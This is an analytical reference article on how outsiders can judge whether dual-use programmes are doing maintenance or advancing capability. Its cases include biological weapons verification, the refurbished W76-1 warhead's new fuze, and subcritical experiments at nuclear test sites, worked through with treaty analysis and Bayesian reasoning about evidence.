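# Telling safety or maintenance work apart from capability advancement in dual-use programmes

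## The problem and a test that outsiders can apply

A dual-use programme does work that can serve both a protective or civil purpose and a harmful or military one. Suppose technicians replace a worn-out guidance part in an old missile. If the new part matches the old specification, the missile works as it did before, and the job is maintenance (for nuclear weapons, officials often call it stewardship). A part that steers more accurately would let the missile hit targets it used to miss. Fitting it is capability advancement, which is work that lets a system or the people who build it do something they could not do before, or do it markedly better. Both jobs can appear in the same budget line, under a heading like "replacement of ageing components".

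Outsiders such as legislators, treaty partners and the public have to judge whether a dual-use programme is doing safety or maintenance work or advancing a capability, usually without seeing much of the programme. They face this problem with the new fuze on the refurbished American W76 submarine warhead, with laboratories that study dangerous germs to defend against them, and with AI companies' safety research, which can also make their models more capable.

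### Why purpose is hard to observe

Much of the difficulty arises because defensive and offensive work require overlapping knowledge. Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006), pointed out that anyone who wants a defence against a biological weapon has to understand how the agent infects people, evades the immune system and resists drugs. A weapons developer needs the same knowledge, so a visitor who watched the experiments would learn what the scientists were studying but very little about why.

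Outsiders can identify weapons work more easily in some fields than in others. Lentzos's *Biological Weapons*, a teaching text last modified in February 2025, compares nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. Nuclear weapons programmes leave unique signatures that instruments can detect at long range, and a militarily significant chemical programme needs factories and stockpiles that show up in overhead photographs. Biological programmes have few features that are both unique to offensive work and visible from outside. A biological weapon is easy to tell apart from a vaccine, but the research, production and testing behind the two can look identical.

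The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), split this "distinguishability" into four attributes:

- whether the military and civilian versions of a technology differ physically;
- whether they come out of different development and production processes;
- whether their owners deploy them differently;
- how fast an owner could convert one into the other.

In the 1970s, civilian space-launch centres looked nothing like missile silos, although both relied on the same rocket technology. Vaynman and Volpe were concerned with distinguishing military from civilian uses. By their measures, maintaining a weapon should be harder to distinguish from improving it, because the maintained and improved missiles share a factory, a silo and a crew, and the conversion may require only a single part.

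Secrecy hides most of the evidence that might distinguish safety or maintenance work from capability advancement. But secrecy alone is poor evidence of capability advancement, because even a purely protective programme has things to hide, starting with the weak points in its protection.

### Intention, activity and result

Arguments about these programmes tend to run together what the leaders intend, what the staff do, and what the work makes possible. The answers can come apart. Suppose the firm that made the old guidance part has closed, and the only replacement on the market happens to be more accurate. Nobody wanted a better missile, the staff did nothing except replace a part, and the missile is better anyway. A sincere safety programme can advance capability in just this way, so proof of sincerity does not settle the matter. (Nor does a hostile intention guarantee a result. Weapons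 programmes fail too.)

Intention gets most of the attention, but it is the worst place to start. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, written by Leitenberg around 2004, describes a study he made in 1970 at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) to find characteristics that would separate offensive from defensive research. He concluded that one could perhaps draw the distinction, but that the verdict on a given project depended largely on what one already knew or suspected about the national programme around it. He conceded that this answer was circular and so lost much of its value. An observer's verdict would mostly reflect how much they already trusted the country, rather than what they had learned from the laboratory.

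Even if outsiders correctly judge a programme's current intention, its results may later be used for another purpose. Roffey, in a text for SIPRI, noted that governments can give a defensive reason for each of a series of sensitive projects, but that this doesn't settle how the results will later be used, or by whom.

Treaties nonetheless make purpose the test, because a list of banned agents would go out of date with each discovery. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans any agent whose type or quantity has "no justification" as protection against disease or for some other peaceful use, without listing specific germs. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless the holder intends them for permitted purposes and the types and quantities fit those purposes. Chayes, Meselson and Smith, in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, call this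 rule by its usual name, the general purpose criterion. Bijl, Cürük and Ding, in *The INTENT Framework* (2025), argue that the criterion already covers pathogens that someone might design with AI, but they also acknowledge the drawback that intent is "practically impossible to prove".

The words about types and quantities help outsiders judge compliance, because an inspector who cannot observe a purpose can still measure a stock and ask whether a vaccine laboratory could use that much. The biological convention's clause on weapons and delivery equipment depends even more on what can be observed, at least as Enemark reads it, because it turns on what an object is "designed" for. He writes that someone may intend to stir paint with a rifle, but the rifle is still designed to fire bullets. Some American government lawyers have read the clause more loosely, so that a defensive intention can make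 the object permissible.

### Five questions

The five questions below are this reference's own synthesis and have no official standing. They shift the argument from intention to things outsiders have some chance of checking.

1. Baseline: what do the people in charge claim will stay the same?
2. Need: does the stated purpose require this work, in this amount?
3. Result: what can someone do afterwards that nobody in the programme could do before?
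4. Discriminating evidence: what would look different if the purpose were capability?
5. Access: who can check, and what can they see?

The baseline comes first because "maintain" means nothing without a level to maintain. For the missile, that level could be the accuracy in the original specification or the accuracy of today's missiles after decades of wear. A programme that restores the original accuracy would stay within the first baseline but exceed the second. Either choice is defensible, but outsiders need the figure in advance, because officials who name a baseline after the work is over can always find one that they have respected.

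The criterion of need is based on the treaties' idea of types and quantities. In 1993, Russia's foreign intelligence service included vaccine stocks larger than real peacetime requirements in a list of warning signs, which Leitenberg reproduces. Vaccines are protective, but a surplus calls for an explanation, which may be as ordinary as cautious planning or a bad forecast.

The question about results leaves out motive, so the answer can embarrass an honest programme. A new ability counts whether it is in the hardware or in the staff, who may have learned how to build something they never built. A "yes" means that capability has advanced, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

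### Evidence and oversight

Between 1993 and 2003, American agencies made several lists of features that might distinguish a biological weapons facility from a legitimate one. The earliest, from the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center, compared about forty characteristics. The table's signs for budgets, staff, facilities, materials and publications come from the lists that Leitenberg reprints. The remaining signs and most of the harmless explanations come from general reasoning.

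| Evidence | Possible sign of capability work | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Funding exceeds the visible output | Waste, or costly safety rules |
| Staff | Two scientists per technician, where one per six is usual | The site does research and makes little |
| Facilities | Guard towers, clearances, quarantine | The site handles deadly viruses |
| Materials | Inputs do not match products | Failed batches, bad records |
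| Publications | No papers, or a sudden fall | Trade secrets, or a lost grant |
| Test results | Trials beyond the old system's limits | Engineers want a safety margin |
| Insiders' accounts | A participant describes another purpose | The source is mistaken or has a motive |

Leitenberg thought the forty characteristics together gave quite a reasonable separation, but warned that a single one may prove nothing. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, certainly hold foreign pathogens and very likely have tight security. Lists can also differ on how to interpret a sign. Dedicated biosafety staff are a mark of a weapons facility on the American lists, whereas Bijl and colleagues treat missing biosafety measures as grounds for suspicion. Both views have some merit, because a competent weapons programme would protect its workers and a reckless one might not. An observer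 can therefore infer very little about a facility's purpose from a well-staffed safety office.

Whoever collects the evidence needs some way in, and there are five common ones:

- Declarations: the programme reports its own sites and activities, which gives others something to check.
- Inspection: outsiders visit and compare what they find with the declaration.
- Prior review: a committee weighs the purpose and the risks before work starts.
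- Audit: outside specialists go through records and procedures.
- Resident assessors: independent people work inside the organisation for long periods and see its routine.

A visit can fall far short of an inspection, as happened in Cuba in 2002. After an American accusation that May, Fidel Castro declared that the doors of Cuba's institutes were open. In 1996 Cuba had named nine leading institutes to the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, and its annual declarations named four with high-containment laboratories. Two were on both lists, making eleven in all. In October 2002 a group organised by the Center for Defense Information in Washington spent three days visiting nine Cuban sites. Leitenberg compared the lists and found that only five of the nine sites visited were among the eleven, and that the group had missed two of the four high-containment sites. The organisers had never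 meant the trip as an inspection, and it could not have confirmed or refuted the accusation.

More access helps inspectors catch violations, but it also shows them more about matters outside the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe describe this as a trade-off between detection and disclosure. It is worse for technologies with high integration, their term for broad use across armed forces and the economy. The purpose of nuclear technology is hard to identify, but the technology is confined to a few specialised places, and states have accepted intrusive inspections of it. The purpose of drones, cyber weapons and space systems is also hard to identify, and these technologies are highly integrated. Among the 24 technologies that Vaynman and Volpe examined, arms control failed to emerge for almost all of those with both features. This suggests that a refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of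 a violation when a technology is highly integrated.

### Weighing an observation

Intelligence analysts have a rule for how far one observation should move an opinion. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an article of 1972 about research at the CIA, gave it in this form:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Zlotnick called evidence diagnostic when those two probabilities differ. In the fourth question, "discriminating evidence" means evidence that makes them differ a lot.

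In an invented case, a ministry says it is only maintaining its old missiles. An analyst starts with a 20% probability that it wants more capability, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. She then learns that its budget has gone up. She would expect that with probability 0.9 if the ministry wanted more capability, and with probability 0.6 if it were only maintaining ageing stock. The ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the odds rise to 0.375 and the probability to about 27%. The budget rise fits her suspicion very well but changes her estimate only slightly, because honest maintenance would probably raise the budget too.

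Suppose she had instead learned that the ministry's acceptance tests demand an accuracy that the old missile never had. She gives this a probability of 0.5 under the capability explanation and 0.05 under maintenance. The ratio is 10, so the odds become 2.5 and the probability rises from 20% to about 71%. A real capability programme would show her this sign only half the time, but it is strong evidence because honest maintenance would hardly ever produce it. Its absence would help the ministry. If she gets to read the test requirements and finds nothing unusual, the ratio is 0.5/0.95, and her 20% falls to about 12%.

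The arithmetic is only as good as its inputs, and Zlotnick spent much of his article on how they go wrong.

A long checklist makes it easy to count related observations as independent evidence. Five independent signs, each as weak as the budget rise, would raise the analyst's estimate from 20% to about 65%. But high walls, clearances, uniformed staff and military money hardly count as separate signs if they all follow from the known fact that an army owns the site.

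Sources may be wrong. If the news about the acceptance tests comes from a defector who would always report real tests but would also report tests one time in ten when there were none, the ratio drops from 10 to just under 4, and the result from 71% to about 49%. Zlotnick added that an analyst's opinion of a source is influenced by what she already believes, which is another case of Leitenberg's circle. In 1962 an analyst who thought Moscow would never be so foolish as to ship missiles to Cuba had an easy reason to disbelieve the refugees who said they had seen them.

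Evidence of a programme's purpose also becomes less reliable over time, because even a genuine maintenance programme can acquire new leaders and new aims. Soviet leaders gave assurances in the summer of 1962 that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, and, as Zlotnick remarked, no government's assurance is a commitment for all eternity.

No formula exists for the starting figure, or prior. Given the same evidence about the acceptance tests, someone who starts at 5% ends at about 34%, and someone who starts at 50% ends at about 91%. They still disagree, but they can now see that the prior is the source of their disagreement and argue about that.

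Analysts who distrust the numbers can still compare explanations systematically by using the method in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. They write the rival explanations across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, then mark which items help distinguish between the explanations. The technique is meant to counter the habit of looking for confirmation (Dhami, 2019). For dual-use programmes, the matrix needs at least three columns, because "maintenance that also advances capability" is a plausible explanation and often the most likely one.

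### The cost of each error

An outsider can accuse an innocent programme or miss a real advance. In 2002 the American official John Bolton said that Cuba had "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort", but offered no evidence. He repeated the charge in 2004, while conceding that the access, reliability and motivation of some sources were questionable. Leitenberg worried that false charges would damage the credibility that earlier administrations had built by exposing real programmes. By 2004 the United States had invaded Iraq, in large part over weapons programmes that its intelligence had got badly wrong.

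False accusations can also harm protective work. In 2001 a campaign group called the Sunshine Project accused German military laboratories of crossing into offensive research, partly because a bacterium they held was resistant to antibiotics. The strain came from a Swedish laboratory and already carried the resistance as a routine research marker. The group later accepted that aggressive intent could be ruled out, but it still wanted vaccine development to stop.

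The Soviet biological weapons programme is the major example of an advance that outsiders missed. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union expanded the programme enormously and put the new part in an ostensibly commercial network called Biopreparat. Lentzos writes that civilian institutes made a better hiding place because Western intelligence services were probably watching the military ones. She estimates that the network employed at least 30,000 people. American analysts already had suspicions. They had seen new construction at known weapons sites in the 1970s and had correctly blamed a 1979 anthrax outbreak on a leak from a military laboratory. But the first defector from Biopreparat still shocked his British and American questioners with what he told them in late 1989.

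Whether to act on the suspicion depends on how probable it is and on the relative harm of the two errors, which varies from case to case. At 71%, or odds of 2.5 to 1, acting makes sense unless a false accusation would do more than 2.5 times the harm of a missed advance. At 27%, acting makes sense only if a missed advance would do more than about 2.7 times the harm of a false accusation.

Bijl and colleagues propose to rate a facility from 1 to 4 on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency, and to average the scores. A rating in the worst tier could trigger a formal investigation without anyone alleging a weapons programme. A mistaken rating would therefore do less harm than a mistaken accusation, and governments might tolerate ratings even if they would reject a verdict of guilty or innocent. But averaging the scores is a mistake. A facility with the best score on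 three indicators and the worst on the fourth averages 1.75, which is in the safe half of the scale, so the average hides the one score that might have set the facility apart.

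## Refurbishing the W76 submarine warhead

The W76 is the most common warhead in the American nuclear arsenal. Between 2008 and 2019, the United States refurbished about half of the W76s it had built so that submarines could carry them for decades longer. Officials presented the work as maintenance, but independent analysts argued that one new part had made the warhead far more dangerous to Russian missile silos. They agree on most of the facts but judge the warhead against different baselines.

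### Keeping warheads without testing them

The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992. Under the Stockpile Stewardship Program, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, looks after the warheads without such tests. Its staff take apart warheads returned from submarines and look for signs of ageing. They also replace the nuclear explosive in some warheads with instruments and fly them on test missiles. They use computer models, old test records and laboratory work, such as subcritical experiments and laser fusion, to help them judge each year whether every type of warhead remains safe and reliable.

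When parts wear out, NNSA can run a life extension programme. Its officials define the term, along with two neighbouring ones, in NNSA's *Warhead Modernization*, a summary from July 2024:

- A life extension programme refurbishes one type of warhead so that it lasts another 20 to 30 years.
- An alteration changes a part, or prescribes an inspection, without changing what the weapon can do in operation.
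- A modification changes the weapon's operational capabilities.

Only two of these definitions mention capability. NNSA defines life extension by years of service, so an outsider cannot tell from the label whether the refurbished warhead can do more than the old one. A "modification" can be ordinary repair, since NNSA also uses modifications to fix defects and replace obsolete parts.

The warhead's name is weak evidence of how much the refurbishment changed it. Engineers mark a significant change with a new number after the hyphen, and the refurbished W76 became the W76-1. In *Ambitious Warhead Life Extension Programs*, Roth, Kristensen and Young pointed out that the W87 had gone through an earlier life extension without getting a new number. But they also suspected that NNSA had begun to give every life-extended warhead a new number, in which case the number no longer distinguishes a large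 change from a small one.

### The W76-1 programme

The original W76 entered service in 1978 with a design life of 20 years. *Administration Increases Submarine Nuclear Warhead Production Plan* (Kristensen, 2007) dates the start of planning for its refurbishment to 1998. In March 2000 the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy departments, approved a first batch of about 800. The Bush administration later raised the plan to roughly 2,000, and by 2017 outside estimates had settled at about 1,600.

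NNSA's fact sheet *W76-1 Life Extension Program* describes the programme as a way to keep a credible deterrent while the stockpile shrank. NNSA extended the warhead's service life from 20 years to 60, finishing the first unit in September 2008 and delivering the first warheads to the Navy in fiscal year 2009. The fact sheet states that the W76-1 meets all the missions and capabilities of the original W76 and "does not provide new military capabilities".

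The engineers replaced ageing materials around and inside the nuclear package. They also fitted a new arming, fuzing and firing system, which keeps the warhead safe until launch and then controls when it explodes. The dispute is about this system, usually called the fuze.

### How a fuze can make up for a miss

Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, Matthew McKinzie of the Natural Resources Defense Council, and Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disputed the official claim in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*, a detailed article published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 2017. They argued that the new fuze had roughly tripled the warhead's killing power, although its yield was still about 100 kilotons and the missile was no more accurate.

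A missile silo is small and very strong, so a warhead has to explode close to it to destroy it. The points that are close enough form a dome over the silo. The old fuze set off warheads at a fixed height, so those that flew slightly too far would pass over the silo and explode beyond the dome. The new fuze lets some of these warheads destroy the silo by measuring their altitude on the way down, calculating how far off course they are, and setting them off at a height where their path is still inside the dome.

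To put a number on this, analysts start with accuracy. They measure it by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the warheads land. Lewis and Postol (1998), in *The Capabilities of Trident against Russian Silo-Based Missiles*, gave the standard formula for the probability that one warhead destroys its target:

P = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

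The lethal radius is the distance within which the explosion destroys the target. If it equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and P is 0.5, by the definition of CEP. If it is twice the CEP, the exponent is 4 and P is about 0.94. The square is there because shots scatter in two dimensions, following a bell curve in each. The formula assumes that the scatter is centred on the aim point and equally wide in every direction. It also assumes that the warhead always works and that it destroys the target if and only if it explodes within the lethal radius.

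Kristensen and colleagues took a silo that could withstand a blast pressure of 10,000 pounds per square inch (psi), which is the least that the American military assumes for the strongest Russian silos. Against such a silo, the W76's lethal radius on the ground and the CEP of its missile, the Trident II, are both about 100 metres. The old fuze therefore gave a kill probability of about one half. Their figures for one warhead are:

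| Target | Old fuze | New fuze |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest silos (10,000 psi) | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Most other hardened targets (2,000 psi) | about 0.83 | 0.99 |

They mention the 0.83 only in passing. The context implies that it is the old fuze's figure, but their wording leaves some doubt.

The "factor of three" compares numbers of warheads. Three old warheads fired at one of the hardest silos would destroy it with probability 1 − 0.5³, or about 0.88, which is close to the probability for a single new one. Using their own measure, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that the new fuzes had only roughly doubled the destructive power of the submarine fleet. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, cited their estimate in 2021.

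The formula also shows what the Navy would have needed to get the same result without a new fuze. For P to reach 0.86, the lethal radius must be about 1.7 times the CEP. The Navy could have achieved that by improving the missile's CEP from 100 metres to about 60, or by building a bigger warhead. Because blast distances grow with the cube root of the yield, the bigger warhead would have needed almost five times the yield, or around 480 kilotons. The W88, the heavy warhead that the Navy already kept for hardened targets, has a yield of 455 kilotons. On these figures, the new fuze made a 100-kiloton warhead about as effective against a silo as a heavy warhead with the old fuze.

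Across a whole force the difference is large. Kristensen and colleagues counted 136 Russian missiles in silos and 506 refurbished W76s on deployed submarines. Two warheads for each silo would use 272 of them. With the old fuze, two shots would leave a silo intact one time in four, so about 34 silos would survive. With the new fuze about three would. (This assumes that every American missile works, that the shots are independent, and that Russia does not launch first.)

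Outsiders made these calculations from public estimates, and the results depend on how strong the silos are. If the silos are weaker than the American military assumes, the old fuze was already fairly effective against them and the gain is smaller. But the new fuze does better in both rows of the table, so the uncertainty is more about how large the improvement is than whether there is one.

### The official reply

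NNSA has not published a rebuttal of the numbers. When a reporter asked about them for Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017), a spokesperson declined to comment on the *Bulletin* article, and a source at the agency said NNSA stood by its claim.

The British government gave a fuller answer, because British submarines also carry Trident missiles and were getting the same fuze. In June 2016 *The Times* reported that Britain was secretly developing a more destructive warhead. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the media* (2016) called the report inaccurate. It said that the new system replaced a similar component that was "becoming obsolete", and that it "does not change the destructive power of the weapon".

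The ministry was right if destructive power means yield, and Kristensen and colleagues agree. But whether a silo survives depends on the warhead, fuze and missile together, and their combined performance had changed.

NNSA's claim is broader than the British one because it covers missions and capabilities. It is hard to defend when the W76-1 is set against the original W76, which is the comparison in NNSA's fact sheet. It is easier to defend for the Navy's submarine warheads as a whole, because the United States could already attack hardened targets from submarines with the W88. The new fuze uses technology first developed for that warhead, and the Navy did not gain the ability to attack a new kind of target.

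Rear Admiral George Nanos, who ran the Navy's strategic missile programme, described the effect of a new fuze in an April 1997 article, available online as the Naval Submarine League's *Strategic Systems Update*. He wrote that the W76's reentry body, the cone that carries the warhead down, had never had a fuze that let it threaten anything except "urban industrial targets". With a different fuze, it could "meet the original D5 hard target requirement" (D5 is another name for the Trident II). By his account, the change would let the warhead do a job it could not do before.

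NNSA's fact sheet includes a photograph of the fuze assembly, so it would be odd to read NNSA as meaning only the nuclear explosive and not the fuze. NNSA has also defined refurbishment, "very generally", as replacing parts with others of nearly identical design or with the same "form, fit, and function", whereas the new fuze has a function that the old one lacked.

The refurbishment is easier to defend as maintenance if the baseline is the whole arsenal. When Nanos wrote, the United States expected to retire its best land-based silo-destroying missiles under START II, an arms treaty that never took effect. He offered the new fuze as a way to make up for the loss at "10 cents on the dollar". A planner who wanted to keep the total number of silo-destroying warheads steady could honestly call this maintenance. To check that claim, outsiders would need the combined total on land and at sea before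 and after the change, which NNSA's fact sheet does not give. In 2007 Kristensen expected the number at sea alone to rise from 400 to 2,400.

Obsolescence gave the Navy a reason to buy a new fuze, but it does not explain why the new fuze had to adjust its height of burst. Planning papers quoted by Kristensen and colleagues show that the engineers had a choice. The Energy Department's stewardship plan for 1996 described the more capable kind of fuze as "an option", and the plan for 1997 gave the aim as letting the W76 benefit from the Trident II's accuracy. Nanos gave the same aim, but he had a motive to oversell because he was addressing supporters of the submarine force and competing with the Air Force for the mission. The Energy Department's planners had no such audience. A project that only replaced an obsolete part would rarely produce planning papers like these.

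People who worked on the weapons have since said much the same. Paul Hommert, who directed Sandia National Laboratories while it developed the newer versions of the fuze, told the Center for Public Integrity that the technology brought "the possibility of additional damage capability". Jon Wolfsthal, a White House adviser under Obama, said that the American ability to destroy hardened targets "was good before, but it's great now".

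So the programme kept an ageing warhead in service and gave it a capability it had lacked. Some of the former officials think the extra capability was useful for disarmament, because a force needs fewer warheads if each is more likely to succeed. Wolfsthal said it had helped persuade military leaders by 2013 that the country could safely cut its deployed warheads by up to a third. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, worries that Russia or China might fire early in a crisis if their leaders expected to lose their missiles in the silos. These officials and Acton all assume that the capability has grown.

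### What outsiders could read, and when

Most of the evidence was public before the first W76-1 existed. In February 1998, ten months after Admiral Nanos's article appeared, Lewis and Postol used it in a briefing for a Russian-American meeting on arms reductions. In March 2007, the Federation of American Scientists' *Small Fuze* set out the case that the new fuze was an upgrade, using Nanos's article and the Energy Department's 1997 plan. Production began in September 2008. The full before-and-after calculation came in March 2017, twenty years after Nanos's article and eight years after the first delivery. By then NNSA had produced about 1,200 of the planned 1,600 warheads.

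Secrecy explains only part of the delay. Nanos had published his remark about fuzes in a magazine for submarine enthusiasts, but a reader needed some technical knowledge to see why it mattered. Kristensen and colleagues think policymakers missed the effect because the change looked minor to anyone without that knowledge.

A legislator could have seen the fuze work as either maintenance or a capability advance, depending on which budget paper they read. In documents for fiscal year 2016, the Defense Department wrote that the fuze added "an efficient hard target kill capability" to submarine missiles, according to Physics Today. The U.S. Navy's paper for that year described follow-on fuze work as improving "reliability, safety, and security". The Air Force told Congress that its version was a "functionally equivalent replacement". GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, reviewed the programme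 in 2009, but its criticisms concerned the schedule and costs. It found that NNSA had no consistent way of setting a cost baseline.

British Defence Secretary Des Browne told the BBC in 2007 that the new fuze was "not an upgrading of the system" and only ensured that it worked "to its maximum efficiency". That description is questionable, because a fuze that raises efficiency against a silo from 50% to 86% improves the system's capability. The government at first denied that it was taking the new reentry body and later confirmed it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *British Submarines to Receive Upgraded US Nuclear Warhead* (2011). Outsiders learned a good deal about the British programme from American documents. In the same article, Kristensen reported that a Sandia publication had openly mentioned a first British trial of the W76-1.

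In June 2016 a member of Parliament asked what the goal of the upgrade was. The minister replied that it would ensure continuity and would "not increase the destructive power of the warhead" (Dunne 2016, *Trident Missiles*). If the member had asked how likely one warhead was to destroy a hardened silo before and after the change, the minister might have refused to answer on grounds of secrecy, but a reply about yield or continuity would have been an obvious evasion.

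### Whether old warheads needed new designs

While the first W76-1s were reaching the Navy, Congress was considering NNSA's proposal for a Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design that would enter service without an explosive test. Its supporters feared that small changes would accumulate in refurbished warheads until nobody could be sure the warheads worked. Critics answered that life extension could go on indefinitely and that an untested design might itself create pressure to resume testing, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* (2009) recorded.

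Congress asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, to compare the two approaches (Arms Control Today, *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades*). In its unclassified *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP) Executive Summary* (2009), JASON found no evidence that accumulated changes had made it riskier to certify the deployed warheads. It concluded that methods like those already in use could extend the warheads' lifetimes for decades "with no anticipated loss in confidence".

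They attached conditions, writing that NNSA's programme for inspecting warheads was becoming inadequate and had to improve. They also found that designers could not add certain new safety and security features inside a missile warhead's nuclear package by refurbishment alone, and would need components from other warhead types or new designs.

Whether the stockpile needs new designs therefore depends partly on how safe the warheads must be. Refurbishment is enough to keep them as safe as they were, but a demand for much safer warheads can be a reason to redesign them. Roth and colleagues suspected that after Congress stopped the replacement warhead, NNSA seized on safety and security to justify major modifications. The agency's plan for fiscal year 2012 referred to "maintaining and modifying" the stockpile. Safer warheads are a real benefit, and the agency's motive is hard to prove. But the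 case shows how a programme can use a protective goal to justify changes that go well beyond upkeep.

JASON's review did not settle the argument about the fuze. Thomas Hunter, then the director of Sandia, wrote to a member of Congress that the panel had concentrated on the nuclear explosive package, and that its findings did not necessarily apply to the other components (Hunter, 2010, *Response to Request Regarding JASON Report on Life Extension Options*). He said that those components age differently and their technology goes out of date, and that Sandia did not believe the stockpile could last for decades without modern replacements. Sandia designs such parts, so Hunter was arguing for his own laboratory's work, but his point is reasonable because thirty-year-old electronics are hard to repair. His argument suggests that the W76 needed a new fuze, but it does not show that the fuze needed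 a new function.

### From the 2010 pledge to openly new options

In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration promised that the United States would not "support new military missions or provide for new military capabilities" in its warheads. By then, W76-1s had been coming off the production line for more than a year. In its fact sheet, NNSA denied that there was any new capability. An official could instead have argued that the fuze was not "new" in 2010 because the decision to include it was old.

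The next review, in 2018, openly called for new options. One was the W76-2, a version of the same submarine warhead with a much lower yield. The United States announced in February 2020 that it had put the weapon into service. Supporters justified it as a response to Russia's many shorter-range nuclear weapons. The New Paradigms Forum's *Strengthening Deterrence and Reducing Nuclear Risks* makes this case. The W76-2 shows why yield is a poor measure of capability, since the government valued the less powerful warhead for giving commanders an option they had lacked.

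Seapower's *Navy Strategic Systems Director* reports that in March 2020 Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, who then held Nanos's old post, told a House subcommittee that the Navy needed a new warhead, the W93, to "pace the threat". In 2023 the government announced the B61-13, a bomb for use against "certain harder and large-area military targets". The stages in the table for the three later programmes come from NNSA's July 2024 summary and will have changed since.

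| Weapon | Official category | Stated reason | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| W76-2 | Modification | Answer Russia's shorter-range weapons | In service by February 2020 |
| B61-13 | Modification | More options against harder and larger targets | Engineering work towards a first unit |
| W87-1 | Modification | Replace the ageing W78 on land-based missiles | Development engineering |
| W93 | Warhead acquisition | Meet needs that no existing warhead can meet | Feasibility study and design options |

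A fourth category, "warhead acquisition", covers warheads that meet a military requirement the existing stockpile cannot. NNSA still requires these warheads to draw on previously tested designs and components and not to need a new explosive test.

The government has said that most of these weapons will add capability, so outsiders no longer have to infer this from an admiral's article and can debate whether the threat justifies the weapon. The W87-1 is less clear, since NNSA classes it as a modification but describes its purpose as continuity.

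Labels that imply no new capability still need checking. NNSA calls its work on the W88 an alteration, a term it defines as work that does not change a weapon's operational capability. But the altered W88 carries a fuze from the same family as the W76-1's, and officials told the Center for Public Integrity that the government intended both warheads to be more destructive than before.

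## Experiments at nuclear test sites

The United States gets part of its evidence that its warheads still work from experiments in tunnels under the Nevada desert, where scientists shock plutonium with high explosives and measure how the metal responds. Russia and China also still use their old test sites. Outsiders want to know whether these experiments comply with the international ban on nuclear explosions and whether they maintain weapons or improve them. An experiment can comply with the ban and still help to improve a weapon, because compliance depends on the physics of the experiment, not its purpose.

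### When a chain reaction sustains itself

A plutonium nucleus that splits releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Physicists use the letter k for the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is 0.9, the chain dies out, and a chain that starts with one fission averages only ten in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² and so on). If k is 1.1, the chain sustains itself and grows, and the hundredth generation after the first fission has nearly 14,000 fissions.

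In a subcritical experiment, k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, stays below 1. A few nuclei still split, as they always do in plutonium, but they release negligible energy. In a very low-yield test, k rises above 1 for a moment and the reaction stops early. Specialists call the smallest of these tests hydronuclear, and their chemical explosive can release more energy than the plutonium. In a full explosion, the reaction runs as it would in a weapon, usually releasing as much energy as thousands of tonnes of TNT or more.

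These categories do not separate safety work from weapons development. During an earlier moratorium, from 1958 to 1961, American scientists ran hydronuclear experiments to check that a warhead would not produce a nuclear explosion in an accident. Today's ban would forbid those experiments, although their purpose was clearly safety, but would allow a subcritical experiment for an entirely new warhead.

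### What a subcritical experiment can teach

The case for treating subcritical experiments as maintenance is that radioactive decay slowly changes plutonium. Engineers who are no longer allowed to explode warheads can use these experiments to compare how old and new plutonium respond to shock, and to check that a newly made part behaves like the original. They use the results to correct their computer models.

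A better model also helps someone design a new weapon. Without explosive tests, NNSA needs models it can trust for the planned W93 as well as for the old warheads. An outsider who saw only the experiment could not tell which warhead would benefit.

How much a country learns from experiments at a test site depends on what it already knows. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the association's director Daryl Kimball, counts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American. China has acknowledged 45. Znews' *Trung Quốc âm thầm mở rộng bãi thử hạt nhân*, a Vietnamese summary of a *Washington Post* investigation, quotes Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks China may need more subcritical tests because it has so little data. He also thinks China has a motive to develop lower-yield warheads, and that its testing work may partly serve that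 aim. Such experiments would count as capability advancement in the sense used here because China's designers would learn something new, even if officials could honestly describe the work as a way to understand warheads China already has.

Many American specialists oppose a return to full testing for the same reason. The experts Losey (2025) interviewed for Defense News in *Experts* agreed that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would too, which would give them a chance to catch up.

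### A ban without a definition

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It does not specify a minimum size for what counts as an explosion. During the negotiations, several nuclear powers wanted to exempt small tests, but they disagreed about the limit and eventually accepted a ban on tests of any yield.

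Governments recorded this "zero-yield" understanding in their statements but not in the treaty text. In a statement published by CTBTO (2019), a group of senior advisers to the treaty's organisation said that all the signatories share it. According to Kimball, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) take the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. The term "zero yield" is therefore slightly misleading, since the limit is k = 1, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, and a subcritical experiment may release a trace of nuclear energy.

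The negotiators had good reason to avoid a definition, because agreeing on one would have forced them to discuss secret experiments in detail. But without one, a government accused of cheating can dispute the standard as well as the facts.

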